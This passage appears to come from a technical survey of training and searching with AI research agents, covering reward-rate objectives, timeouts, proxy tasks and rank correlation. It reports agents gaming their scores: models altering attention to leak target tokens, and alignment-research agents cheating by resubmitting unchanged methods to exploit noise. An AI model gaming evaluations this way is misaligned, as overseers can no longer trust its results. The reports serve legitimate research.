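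They trained Qwen3.5-4B on 22 MLE-bench tasks to maximise reward per unit of time, and compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning on the score alone. Within a fixed budget of running time, the reward-rate agent's average score was 19.2% better, excluding the tasks with the largest and smallest improvements. On a task to identify the author of a passage of horror fiction, it used a logistic regression that took 5 seconds and had an error of 0.469. The ordinary agent used boosted trees that took 13 seconds and had an error of 0.727. Scoring within a fixed time suits the reward-rate method, and the result does not show which agent would do better without a time limit.

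The second test was a race to train nanoGPT to a validation loss of 3.28. The reward-rate agent's margin below that target was 85.7% larger than the ordinary agent's, but the margins were small. For example, if the ordinary agent finished 0.010 below the target, the reward-rate agent would finish about 0.019 below. Both agents earned more for faster programs here, since the ordinary agent's reward was based on how quickly its programs reached the target. The test therefore compares two ways of trading time against loss, with two repetitions of ten updates each.

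Tian and Yang report no ablations on the machine-learning tasks. They test the components of their method only on bandits, simulated problems in which a learner repeatedly picks from a list of options with uncertain rewards and durations. In those tests, their method matched or beat an older algorithm that must search through all possible policies, and a standard policy gradient did worse than the variant they recommend. On the real tasks, the time penalty also determines which earlier programs the agent sees and tries to improve, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from this side effect and how much from the penalty itself.

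### Which runs each method favours

The two methods have opposite effects. The table uses the same two runs, with a rate of 0.05 per minute and their mean as the baseline.

| | Ten minutes, score 0.8 | One minute, score 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advantage | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Duration-aware advantage | +0.09 | −0.01 |
| Relative reward | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Advantage from relative reward | −0.175 | +0.175 |

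The duration-aware update strengthens the push toward the slow run. The relative reward reverses that push at any rate above about 0.011 per minute, because the deduction for nine extra minutes is then larger than the extra 0.1 in score.

A developer who cares about the quality of the final result, and can wait for it, should maximise the ordinary reward with no penalty for time, and correct only for slow runs that go missing. A better training method for a large model may be worth any number of ten-minute experiments. The reward rate makes sense when time is scarce and the rewards of separate runs add up, as when an agent works through a long queue of unrelated tasks. It fits poorly when only the best result counts, because ten classifiers that score 0.7 are not worth more than one that scores 0.8.

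Adding a constant to every score can also change which run has the higher reward rate, although it doesn't change which run an ordinary agent should choose. Suppose a trivial program already scores 0.69 and the developer rewards only the improvement on it. The slow run then earns 0.11 in ten minutes, or 0.011 per minute, and the fast run earns 0.01 in one minute, so the slow run now has the higher rate. A developer who uses this objective needs to set zero at a meaningful score, such as that of a sensible default.

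### What a time limit teaches

Almost every system stops runs that exceed a time limit. Tian and Yang allowed ten minutes on most tasks, so neither of their agents could learn to write a program that needs an hour. A limit also affects programs that usually finish in time. If a slow program scores 0.8 when it finishes but has a 20% chance of timing out and earning 0, its expected reward is 0.64, which is lower than that of a program that always finishes and scores 0.7.

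*DLER* (2025) observed a similar effect with a limit on answer length. Early in training, the model earned zero on all 16 attempts at about half the prompts, mainly because its answers were too long. These prompts provided no signal, so the model learned mostly from easy ones it could already answer briefly.

Giving zero reward to runs that reach a limit can also punish good work. In *SWE-Master* (2026), which trained agents to repair software, about 20% of early episodes ran out of tokens or turns without submitting anything. Tests of the unsubmitted work showed that 24.3% of these episodes had already solved the problem. Many of these agents had kept testing a correct repair. The zeros lowered the average reward and eventually made training collapse. To solve this, *SWE-Master* submitted whatever the agent had when it reached the limit and gave half the normal reward if it worked. It also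 told the agent after every turn how many turns remained.

Masking leaves timed-out runs out of the update, so the agent learns nothing about the risk of running over. Suppose an ambitious experiment scores 0.8 when it finishes but times out nine times in ten. If timeouts count as zero, its average reward is 0.08. If the trainer masks them, the average is 0.8, and the experiment looks better than a reliable one that scores 0.7. The agent gets no update at all from an experiment that always times out. Masking can also leave too little data to learn from. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which so many answers hit the length limit that masking them removed most of the data and learning stalled. Raising the limit fixed the problem.

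Masking is appropriate for failures the agent could not have prevented, like the AppWorld server faults. SWE-Master masks such errors too, but not episodes in which the agent used up its own budget. *AgentCPM-Explore* (2026) removes episodes in which a tool responds too slowly, which is sensible if the tool is someone else's search engine. But when the slow tool is a training script the agent wrote, the agent caused the delay, and the reward should reflect that. A run that times out can still be scored. Tian and Yang keep any nanoGPT run that printed a validation loss before the limit, score it on the loss it reached, and penalize it for the time it used.

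## Choosing between training the model and searching when episodes are few

A developer whose experiments take minutes or hours can usually run a few hundred to a few thousand of them, which is not many for reinforcement learning. The developer can instead leave the weights unchanged and *search*, where the model proposes experiments, a program runs them, and the results go into the prompt for the next proposals. Another option is to fine-tune the model on stored trajectories, usually from a stronger model's episodes.

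### Searching with a fixed model

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* compares search with reinforcement learning on two research problems. The first is to speed up nanoGPT. The second is to improve the training method in a program that uses GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Each new method for the second problem is scored by the highest validation accuracy it reaches in a fixed time. The unmodified program reaches 48.0%.

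The model writes its ideas in ordinary language. For each idea, the automated executor keeps the first patch that applies cleanly, and a scheduler finds free GPUs to run the code. The model may propose anything from a new learning rate to a new architecture, so the team had to prevent changes that would make the score invalid. Several times during development, models changed the attention mechanism in a way that let the network see the tokens it was supposed to predict. The team then froze the evaluation settings and had the network predict one token at a time in the final validation.

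The score depends on the executor as well as the idea. For the mathematics task, 84% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ideas gave a valid result when it implemented them itself, but only 42% did when GPT-5 implemented them.

The search is *evolutionary*, meaning it builds new candidates from the best earlier ones. The first round has 50 fresh ideas for mathematics or 80 for nanoGPT. In the next round, half of the new ideas are variants of earlier ones that beat the baseline. For the other half, the model gets a random sample of past ideas with their results and has to propose something completely different. The share of variants grows in later rounds. Ten rounds use 500 ideas for mathematics and 800 for nanoGPT.

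| | Mathematics accuracy | nanoGPT time to a loss of 3.28 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 48.0% | 35.9 minutes |
| Best result from search | 69.4% | 19.7 minutes |
| Best human result | 68.8% | 2.1 minutes |

Claude 4.5 Sonnet found the winning mathematics recipe within the first 150 ideas. It tuned the settings after finding that a plain policy gradient with the group mean as baseline worked better than full GRPO. The human score is the best entry from students on a Stanford course, who had the same limit on training time. The lead of 0.6 points is small and may be partly luck, because the search result is the highest of hundreds of validation scores. On nanoGPT, Claude 4.5 Opus made training 1.8 times as fast, while the best entry on the public leaderboard made it 17 times as fast.

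Feedback from earlier rounds helped. With GPT-5 on nanoGPT, search and independent sampling started at about the same level, but search was clearly ahead from the second batch on. That comparison ends at 240 ideas. Over the full ten rounds, only Opus kept improving. Sonnet and GPT-5 levelled off early, so a developer can't count on more rounds to improve results.

### Why the average rose and the best idea did not

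The Stanford team used reinforcement learning with GRPO to train Qwen3-30B, a smaller open model. On mathematics, the average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds of 256 ideas. On nanoGPT, the average rose from 0.194 to 0.246. The best reward in each round fluctuated without a clear upward trend, although both runs used more than ten times as many ideas as the searches.

The searches used much stronger models, so the comparison does not show that search beats training for a given model. The rise in the average is also less impressive than it looks, because the trained model's average was still well below the 0.48 that an idea that changed nothing would earn on mathematics. Much of the possible improvement lay in avoiding failed runs, which earn zero.

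The policy avoided them by proposing easy changes. Two ideas, swapping one normalisation layer for another and averaging the weights of several checkpoints, accounted for 119 of the last 128 nanoGPT proposals, up from 51 of the first 128. The model's reasoning also became shorter. In the first 20 rounds, ideas that followed long reasoning ran successfully less often than those that followed short reasoning. The team hypothesises that longer reasoning leads to more complicated ideas, which are harder to implement, and that training therefore discourages it.

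The narrow scale of the nanoGPT reward makes this pressure severe. The best idea from the search reached a loss of 3.141, which earns 0.318, while the unchanged baseline earns 0.307. If a trivial change always runs, an idea that good must run more than 96% of the time to have a higher expected reward. On mathematics, the best idea needs to run only 69% of the time, but the best reward did not improve there either, so the narrow reward scale can't be the whole explanation.

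A policy can also collapse for reasons unrelated to failure. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) analyses tasks where every correct answer earns the same reward. An approach with a small early lead appears in more samples, so it receives more reinforcement and becomes even more common. Other approaches eventually stop appearing in the samples, so training can no longer reinforce them. Many nanoGPT ideas score close to the baseline, so something similar probably happened there.

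In the search records, GPT-5's nanoGPT ideas that only changed existing settings had an average loss of 3.254 and a lowest loss of 3.195. Its ideas for new algorithms had a much worse average, 3.894, but their lowest loss was 3.170. A policy trained to maximise the average result would therefore learn to avoid the group that contains the best idea.

The team tried three remedies on the mathematics task:

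- Adding ideas and results from the previous round to the prompt brought no significant improvement.
- A bonus for longer output stopped the reasoning from shrinking, but the total reward did not rise. The bonus could reach 0.3, about as much as the average idea earned for accuracy, so the policy had a strong incentive simply to write more.
- A penalty for repeating the wording of the previous round's ideas kept the ideas varied, but accuracy rose no faster than without it.

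The team stopped these runs early, so the results rule out a quick fix but not one that would appear only in longer runs. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* proposes instead to keep training on stored past successes so that rare approaches do not disappear.

It is unclear whether the objective or the executor is the bigger problem. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) uses this question to test language models' judgment. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to fix the objective, because over 90% of ideas already ran. GPT-OSS 120B, like the original researchers, chose to improve the executor so that complex ideas would run too. The 90% figure comes from Claude models implementing their own nanoGPT ideas, but the rewards in the reinforcement learning run imply a lower rate at the start, so a better executor would probably have helped.

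### Training for a single best result

In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) train a model on one problem and keep only the best solution it finds. The training objective uses exponentials of the reward, like the *Frontis-MA1* advantage, so the best attempts dominate the update. Most attempts start from an earlier solution instead of from nothing. The program that picks the starting point favours solutions that have led to a high *maximum* score and ones it has rarely tried.

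They tested these parts separately on a GPU programming competition, where the goal is to make one matrix operation run as fast as possible. Each version had the same number of attempts.

| Starting point | Weight updates | Best run time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | None | 5,352 |
| From scratch | Average reward | 5,329 |
| From scratch | Exponential objective | 5,274 |
| Earlier solutions | None | 2,061 |
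| Earlier solutions | Average reward | 1,986 |
| Earlier solutions | Exponential objective | 1,203 |

The fastest human program took 1,371 microseconds. Ordinary reinforcement learning was hardly better than sampling from the untrained model, which matches the Stanford result. Starting from earlier solutions brought most of the gain without any training, and the exponential objective made a large difference only when combined with starting from earlier solutions. The table gives one run per version, so the small differences mean little.

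The benefit of training also varies between problems. On a task that involved removing noise from gene-activity data, an evolutionary search using the same model with fixed weights scored 0.70 and 0.71 on two datasets, while the full training method scored 0.71 and 0.73.

Each training run used 25,600 attempts, and the model's computation cost about \$500. That many attempts is practical when each experiment times a short program, but testing the same number of nanoGPT ideas would take about 85,000 GPU-hours.

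### Training on single steps

A developer who wants a generally better agent has to change its weights, and running whole episodes for that is slow. *ML-Agent* avoids most of the waiting by rewarding individual steps. Liu and colleagues first had GPT-4o-mini work through nine machine-learning tasks, stored 10,000 trajectories of up to 15 steps each, and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate them. Then they took 10,000 situations from the middle of those trajectories and had the model choose just the next action in each. The trainer ran that action, rewarded the result and moved on to another stored situation.

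In symbols, ordinary training maximises the reward over the situations that the policy itself reaches:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi_\theta},\; a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(s,a)\right]$$

Here $d^{\pi_\theta}$ is the distribution of situations that the policy $\pi_\theta$ visits. To sample from it, the trainer has to rerun all the earlier steps of an episode whenever the policy changes. Step-wise training replaces $d^{\pi_\theta}$ with $d^{\pi_e}$, the fixed distribution of situations in the stored trajectories.

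Liu and colleagues found that, on ten tasks the agent had not trained on, step-wise training gave an average improvement of 15.9% over a simple starting program, while training on whole episodes gave 2.9%. Both runs began from the same fine-tuned model and made 39 updates, and the whole-episode run took far more GPU time. But two tasks account for almost four-fifths of the step-wise agent's total improvement, and on six of the ten it improved the score by less than 2%.

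Across all 13 test tasks, the small model's average improvement was 16.4%. GPT-5 achieved 18% to 21%, depending on the program that ran it. An episode with the small model cost less than a cent, while GPT-5 could cost over twenty times as much for a similar result. Training can therefore pay for itself if the developer plans to use the agent many times.

The fixed situations don't fully match those the trained agent meets when it works alone, because its fifth step then follows from its own first four. If it makes mistakes that GPT-4o-mini did not make, it ends up in situations it never practised. Liu and colleagues argue that the situations an agent reaches change only slightly once it can use its tools properly. Their evidence is indirect, since they show only that the agent does well in complete episodes.

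Rewarding only the next step also makes the agent short-sighted. Reading a log earns 0, even if it would make the following edit much better, so the agent learns to prefer any edit with a positive expected reward. Training also penalizes an edit that lowers accuracy now but makes a larger gain possible later.

Step-wise training still requires collecting whole episodes. Each stored trajectory could run for 30 minutes, so collecting 10,000 of them may have taken up to 5,000 machine-hours. The method suits a developer who already has such a collection or expects to reuse it.

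### Imitating stored trajectories

Reinforcement learning can be left out. Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026), in *ML-AutoResearch*, had GPT-5 create 555 machine-learning tasks and attempt each up to 256 times. They used the measured results only to filter the trajectories, keeping those that beat the task's baseline or scored well against other attempts. This cut the set from about 34,000 to 17,000.

They then fine-tuned three sizes of the Qwen3 model on these records. Scores on MLGym, a benchmark of machine-learning research tasks, rose by 5.7% to 9.1%. On another benchmark, MLAgentBench, the largest model's score rose from 0.126 to 0.420, with wide variation between runs. Liu and colleagues had less success with imitation alone. On unfamiliar tasks, their model's average improvement was close to zero until they added reinforcement learning. They had only nine tasks, which may be part of the reason.

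Imitation requires no new experiments while the student trains, and several students can learn from the same records. But it depends on what the teacher can do. The teacher, GPT-5, never beat the baseline on 195 of the 555 tasks, so the records contain no successes on those tasks.

### Automated alignment researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used search on ten alignment failures, including deception, flattery of users and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running on a fixed Claude Opus 4.8 looked for a way to train it out of a small open model. Each method could use one H200 GPU for about 30 minutes, and a run lasted up to 48 hours.

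A separate evaluator scored each trained model on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark $b$, it calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions and is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. The evaluator also disqualified methods that clearly damaged general abilities.

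The agents received the overall score, the score on each benchmark and the verdict on general abilities. Results and code went to a leaderboard and a forum so agents could build on one another's work. Each attempt began in a fresh session, and a memory file recorded what the agent had already tried. When the team removed the forum in a test on flattery, the share of the gap closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, though this was a single run.

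An agent cost about \$4 an hour in model use, so five agents for 48 hours cost at most \$960. A search scored roughly 150 methods, which adds about 75 H200-hours for training, plus the evaluations. In an earlier project, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, agents looked for ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports a higher cost for that project, \$22 per agent-hour including model training, or about \$18,000 for 800 hours. The agents closed 97% of the performance gap left by the weak supervision, while two researchers closed 23% after working on it for a week.

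In the ten-failure study, the top method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The agents' best methods outscored the best ideas from 28 human researchers on all seven failures the humans worked on. However, the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping that noise would raise its score.

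The check on general abilities was also fairly loose. On all ten failures, the winning methods lowered the target model's instruction-following score, by up to 12 points, and still passed because the test was too small to confirm drops of that size.

These searches also narrowed, but this did less harm than in the Stanford training run. On flattery, 98% of the methods had the model learn from its own non-flattering answers, and scores kept rising. On two other failures, the agents switched to a different kind of training when it gave better results. A model with fixed weights can switch like this because it can still propose alternatives that a policy may almost never sample after heavy reinforcement.

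### Which method to choose

If the aim is one excellent result, a developer with a few hundred experiments should search with the strongest model available and start new attempts from the best earlier ones. Finding the mathematics recipe took at most 150 ideas, and each alignment search tried about 150 methods. In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried just over 50 sets of training data on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Training on the problem becomes attractive when experiments are cheap enough to run tens of thousands, and the training should then favour the best attempts over the average.

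A model has to be trained to do better on new tasks, because what a search finds stays in the prompt and the records. The examples here used 10,000 to 17,000 stored trajectories, although none of the studies tested how few would be enough. The variety of tasks also matters. When Liu and colleagues increased the number of tasks in reinforcement learning from three to six to nine, the average improvement on unfamiliar tasks rose from about 3% to 6% to 16%. A developer who can run only a few hundred new episodes should therefore start from existing trajectories and spread the new episodes across as many different tasks as possible.

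The same budget can also serve both aims. *CURIO* (2026), which studies exploration during this kind of discovery, calls search and policy learning complementary. A developer can search first, store every trajectory including the failures, and fine-tune on the best ones once there are enough.

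## Making the experiment smaller

A developer can get more episodes from the same budget by shrinking the experiment. A *full run* is the experiment at the size the developer cares about, and a *proxy run* is a smaller, cheaper version that stands in for it. If the developer wants a better way to train language models, the ideas that do better in proxy runs also have to do better in full runs. If the aim is instead a more skilful agent, the experiment can produce something useless, such as a classifier for 147 artificial pictures of roads, as long as what the agent learns carries over to real tasks.

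### What a developer can cut

| Cut | How it saves compute | What changes for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Each pass over the data is shorter | Overfitting becomes a bigger danger, and simple or ready-trained models do relatively well |
| Model size | Each step needs less computation and memory | The best settings may differ from those of a large model |
| Training steps | The run ends sooner | Slow starters look bad, while ideas that make each step slower escape any penalty |
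| Evaluations | The run needs fewer repeats or test examples | Luck decides more of the comparisons |
| Wall-clock time | Every run ends at a known moment | An idea has to justify any time it adds to a step |

Cutting the data usually cuts the test set too, which makes the reward noisier. If a classifier is right with probability $p$, its measured accuracy on $n$ test examples has a standard error of

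$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 70% accuracy, the standard error of measured accuracy is 0.5 percentage points with 10,000 test examples and 8.4 points with 30. On 30 examples, a classifier with a true accuracy of 75% gets an average of only 1.5 more right than one with a true accuracy of 70%. Testing both on the same examples removes some of the noise, but the rest still affects the advantages that GRPO computes.

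The agent can also decide how to shrink the experiment. Falck and colleagues ask Faraday for the most faithful scaled-down version of an experiment that doesn't fit its limits, so it is also trained to choose what to cut. They showed some of the results to researchers who wrote the original papers. The comments included praise for a "nice and clever toy task design" and an objection that "the problem selected is probably too easy".

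### How 60 competitions became 848 small tasks

Zhou and colleagues cut the data drastically. They started from 60 Kaggle competitions with an average of about 4.09 million samples each, and had language models turn them into new tasks with 50 to 200 samples. The work has four steps:

1. A "data strategist" reduces a competition to its structure, such as the type of data and the number of classes. It then chooses a new subject, adds a difficulty such as blur, and writes a hidden rule for the labels.
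2. An "ML developer" writes a program that generates the data and applies the rule. The program also trains several baseline methods, whose scores set the thresholds for the medals.
3. An "MLOps engineer" writes the evaluation script and tests it on a dummy submission of random predictions.
4. A "technical writer" describes the task without revealing the answers.

The road-damage task began as a competition to identify animals in photographs. Its labels depend on features such as contrast and the share of edge pixels. The pictures come in sequences of up to five frames, each blurrier than the last, and the blur causes some minor damage to be labeled "intact".

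Of 1,200 task specifications, 1,119 led to a working data program within five attempts, and 1,106 of those led to a working evaluation script within three. A final check required the thresholds to be in the right order and the highest one to beat the dummy submission. This left 912 tasks, 848 for training and 64 for validation. The lower thresholds didn't have to beat the dummy submission, so random guesses may earn part of the reward on some tasks.

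To find out whether the tasks measure skill, Zhou and colleagues compared four models on 64 tasks. Claude 4.5 Sonnet won 93% of its comparisons, and the three weaker models won between 26% and 40%. But an agent might also learn to guess the kind of formula a language model would write, a skill that is of no use on real data.

Cutting the average execution from 196 seconds to 14 shortens an episode of twenty executions from about 65 minutes to about 5. Training took 100 updates. If every update waits for one set of such episodes, all running in parallel, the executions alone take about 8 hours instead of 109.

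The data shrank by a factor of roughly 30,000 but the execution time by a factor of only 14, so much of the remaining time is probably fixed overhead, such as loading software libraries. If execution time grew linearly with the number of samples, 10,000 samples would add less than half a second. The true figure is surely higher for images, but the datasets could probably have been much larger, and the scores less noisy, with little added time.

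A simpler method would be to keep a random subset of each real dataset. Zhou and colleagues reject this because it would change the fixed test set and make the human leaderboard scores useless as thresholds. It would, but a developer could set new thresholds by training baselines on the subset, as Zhou and colleagues do for their artificial tasks. Their stronger objection is that subsampling 60 competitions still leaves only 60 tasks. They did not test subsampling, so it is unclear whether artificial data train an agent better than small pieces of real data.

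### Results on real Kaggle tasks

Zhou and colleagues tested their agents on MLE-bench Lite, the 22 tasks classed as easy in MLE-bench, none of which were among the seeds. During training, the agents worked in ReAct, a plain loop in which the model reasons, calls a tool and reads the output. For the test, they also worked in AIDE and a similar search program, AIRA.

| Model | Framework | Medals before training | Medals after training |
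|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | ReAct | 3 of 22 | 5 of 22 |
| Qwen3-14B | ReAct | 4 | 5 |
| Qwen3-14B | AIDE | 6 | 7 |
| Qwen3-14B | AIRA | 2 | 5 |
| Qwen3-30B | ReAct | 3 | 6 |
| Qwen3-30B | AIDE | 3 | 3 |
| Qwen3-30B | AIRA | 4 | 6 |

One task is worth 4.5 percentage points, so an impressive percentage can come from very few tasks. In ReAct, the 30B model doubled its medal rate by winning three more medals. In AIDE, its medal count did not increase, and neither did the number of tasks on which it beat the median human.

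Repeated tests of a different agent give an idea of the noise. In *MLExpert*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran an untrained 35-billion-parameter model on the same 22 tasks three times. The average medal rate had a standard error of 5.5 points, which implies that single evaluations varied by about 9.5 points, or two tasks. Most of the differences in the table are no larger than that, but none of the seven is negative, which would be unlikely if training had done nothing.

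On MLE-Dojo, a set of 62 other Kaggle tasks, the score reflects how many human competitors the agent outranks. With MLE-Dojo's own framework, the 30B model rose from 29.1 to 38.6 and the 14B model from 9.6 to 12.6. With AIDE, the 30B model rose from 26.0 to 28.7 and the 14B model only from 37.7 to 37.9. AIDE selects which program to improve next, so an agent that has learned to run its own loop may have less opportunity to use that skill. This can't fully explain the smaller gains, because AIRA also organises the search and the gains there were larger.

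Part of the improvement is in reliability. In ReAct, the 30B model went from making valid submissions on 15 of the 22 tasks to making them on all 22. But the 8B model won two more medals with one fewer valid submission, so it must also have learned something about modelling.

Du and colleagues trained their model, MLExpert, on real competitions without shrinking them. Imitating other models' trajectories raised its medal rate from 37.9% to 62.1%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 72.7%, close to the 77.3% of GPT-5.6 Sol. The gain from reinforcement learning was 10.6 points, compared with 4.5 to 13.6 points for the artificial tasks in ReAct. The models and time limits differ too much to say whether real competitions or artificial tasks are better for training.

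Full-size tasks made ordinary GRPO hard to use. When Du and colleagues rewarded complete episodes, the trainer spent 87.6% of its time waiting for data, and the medal rate ended at 56.1%, below where it had started. They improved the medal rate by instead rewarding each stretch of work between two experimental results, which also cut the waiting time to 39.3%.

### Fixing the training time

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* limits training time instead of data. In the public nanoGPT contest, the score is the time a program takes to reach a validation loss of 3.28. A poor idea could take far longer than a good one or never reach that loss, so using this score as the reward would make the cost of a batch unpredictable. The paper therefore uses the inverse of the loss after 25 minutes as the reward.

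A fixed time favours ideas that help early. Suppose the losses of two ideas after $t$ minutes are

$$L_A(t) = 3.10 + \frac{4}{t} \qquad\qquad L_B(t) = 3.00 + \frac{7}{t}$$

These curves are invented. After 25 minutes, A is ahead with a loss of 3.26 against B's 3.28. B overtakes A at 30 minutes, and after two hours B's loss is 3.06 and A's is 3.13. A would also win under the contest's scoring, because it reaches 3.28 in 22 minutes and B takes 25. B would win only with a lower target, such as 3.05, which A never reaches.

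The rule rewards faster code and settings that lower the loss quickly. It disadvantages larger models and anything else that needs a long run to show a benefit. Averaging the weights of several checkpoints suits the rule because it can lower the final loss without extra training steps. It was one of the two ideas the Stanford policy converged on, and part of the best idea from the search.

The team retested that best idea with the contest's score, and it was much faster than the baseline. This confirms one winner, but it doesn't show whether ideas with worse 25-minute scores would have done better in the contest, or whether the winner would still help a larger model.

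The score a program reaches in a fixed time also depends on the hardware. The unmodified program reached a loss of 3.255 within the search's 25 minutes, but under contest conditions, on 8 H100 GPUs, it needed 35.9 minutes to reach the easier target of 3.28. The search probably ran on faster hardware. Changing GPUs halfway through the agent's training would therefore change its rewards.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy uses an even shorter limit in autoresearch, a program in which an agent repeatedly edits the training script of a small language model. According to Garry's List, every run lasts exactly five minutes, whatever the agent changed. On a single GPU, that is one-fortieth of the GPU time used for a nanoGPT idea. The score is validation loss in bits per byte of text. Loss per token depends on how a model divides text into tokens, so it would not allow a fair comparison between models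 with different vocabularies. According to Fortune (2026), Karpathy thinks agents can optimise any metric that is efficient to evaluate or has more efficient proxies, "such as training a smaller network".

### From small experiments to large ones

Results on MLE-bench Lite show that practice on tiny datasets can help on ordinary ones, but even ordinary Kaggle tasks are small compared with training a large language model. Falck and colleagues tested a larger increase in scale. They gave Faraday eight replication tasks with up to eight hours and eight B300s (a newer data-centre GPU), or up to 64 GPU-hours. The agent's training episodes had used at most a seventh of a GPU-hour.

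Faraday scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8 on average and on five of the eight tasks. If the two were equally good, Faraday would win at least five of the eight about 36% of the time. Each agent attempted each task only once, and Falck and colleagues had not checked whether their judge agrees with human experts on experiments of this size. Faraday also had GPT-5.5 to write its code, so some of its skill in handling large runs may have come from GPT-5.5. Still, the result suggests that training on small experiments had not made Faraday useless on large ones.

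Guo, Chawla and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLLMResearch*, tested the jump more directly, for a narrower skill. Their agent chooses settings for language-model experiments, such as the learning rate or the mixture of training data, and gets the results from a store of completed runs. It trained on small and medium experiments and then had up to five tries at larger ones, with models of up to 7 billion parameters or up to 20 billion training tokens. The measure is *regret*:

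$$\text{regret} = \frac{y_{\text{best}} - y_{\text{found}}}{y_{\text{best}} - y_{\text{worst}}}$$

Here $y_{\text{found}}$ is the best result the agent found, and the other two are the best and worst results that any method in the comparison found. Training lowered the average regret from 0.247 to 0.035.

In each training prompt, the agent saw the best settings from smaller experiments and had to choose settings for a larger one, so it could learn how good settings change with size. In one case, the untrained model reasoned that more data calls for a higher learning rate and picked the highest available. The trained agent also considered that larger models need lower rates, and chose a moderate one.

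Guo and colleagues then made the training examples misleading by keeping only experiments whose best learning rate was the worst choice at the larger size. The agent did worse, but it recovered quickly when they added experiments that were not misleading. An agent therefore needs to see more than one size to learn how size matters, and the tasks of Zhou and colleagues come in only one size.

### What tiny tasks leave out

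An agent that trains models on 150 samples can load the whole dataset at once without running out of memory. It has no reason to read data in pieces, split a model across GPUs or save checkpoints in case a machine fails. It also never sees a large training run become unstable after many hours, so it can't learn to spot the warning signs or decide whether to restart.

Time limits remove other decisions. Zhou and colleagues stopped each execution after 90 seconds in training but allowed four hours in the test on real tasks. They also masked the episodes that ran over, so their agents got no practice in judging whether a three-hour run is worth the wait. Such a limit can also exclude good solutions. In one of MLExpert's solutions, for a task to recognise birds from recordings, the agent moved from simple audio features to fine-tuning a large pretrained audio model and raised its score from 0.58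 to 0.964. That fine-tuning would probably not finish in 90 seconds.

Long projects also require an agent to keep track of its own work. Zhou and colleagues trained a 30B agent on episodes of at most twenty turns. It won more medals as they raised the limit to thirty, but did worse beyond that because its history no longer fitted into the model's context. The agent lost track of what it had tried and often repeated itself.

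*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) follows an agent through a project with a deadline of 120 hours, later extended by 24. The agent repeated a negative finding on models from 3 to 14 billion parameters, using about 7 GPU-hours each time. Near the end, it tested a new method for nine hours on three A100s, and the method failed. An agent whose experiments all take 14 seconds never has to decide whether to risk 27 GPU-hours on one idea.

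*RSIGym* (2026) keeps such decisions in the task by giving the agent a budget for the whole episode. Each operation returns its cost, the agent can check its balance at any time, and a training run stops when the budget runs out. The agent has to decide how much to spend on data, training and evaluation. The budget caps the cost of an episode without making every experiment small, and the developer can vary it between episodes.

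Adding a few large tasks would only slightly reduce the number of episodes on small ones. With 1,000 GPU-hours and the execution times from Zhou and colleagues, a developer who uses a tenth of the time on ordinary Kaggle tasks gets about 90 episodes on those and more than 11,000 on the small ones. Ninety episodes may be too few to teach an agent much about long runs, but the developer could at least use them to check whether progress on the small tasks carries over.

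## Checking whether small runs rank ideas as full runs do

The developer mainly needs proxy runs to rank ideas in the same order as full runs would. A proxy run can still provide a good reward when its score is wrong. If every idea scores 0.1 lower on a small model than on a large one, GRPO computes the same advantages, because it only compares ideas within a group.

### Measuring agreement on a few pairs

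*Rank correlation* measures how closely two sets of results agree on the order of the same candidates, from −1 for opposite orders to +1 for identical ones. To estimate it, the developer runs $n$ ideas at both sizes and ranks them twice. Spearman's version uses the difference $d_i$ between the two ranks of idea $i$:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Kendall's rank correlation is the share of pairs of ideas that come out in the same order in small and full runs, minus the share that come out in opposite orders.

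*Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a model of 0.5 billion parameters with one of 7 billion on five random sets of hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). The Spearman correlation was 0.90 and the Kendall correlation 0.80. With five candidates, that means the two sizes disagreed about a single pair of neighbours. The result is encouraging but imprecise. An approximate 95% interval for a correlation is

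$$\tanh\!\left(\operatorname{arctanh}\rho \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

which here runs from about 0.1 to 0.99. With 30 pairs and a measured correlation of 0.7, it runs from 0.45 to 0.85.

The ideas should come from the policy and cover the whole range of proxy scores. Ideas that crash at both sizes should be counted separately, because a few shared zero scores can produce a high correlation even if the proxy scores don't distinguish between working ideas.

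Full runs are noisy too. Karpathy's nanochat, a program for training small chat models, has a contest to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, as quickly as possible. Models are tested on CORE, a score that combines 22 evaluations. nanochat's *Leaderboard* lists seven runs of the same program, with scores from 0.251 to 0.268. GPT-2 scores 0.2565, so four of the runs beat it and three did not. Validation loss is less noisy, so it is a better measure to check a proxy against, as long as the dataset stays the same.

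### What an imperfect proxy costs

Suppose the developer picks the idea with the best proxy score. Measure proxy scores and full-scale gains in standard deviations from their means, and assume they are jointly normal with correlation $r$. An idea with proxy score $x$ then has an expected full-scale gain of $rx$. The best of $n$ ideas by proxy therefore has an expected gain of

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gain}] = r\,m_n$$

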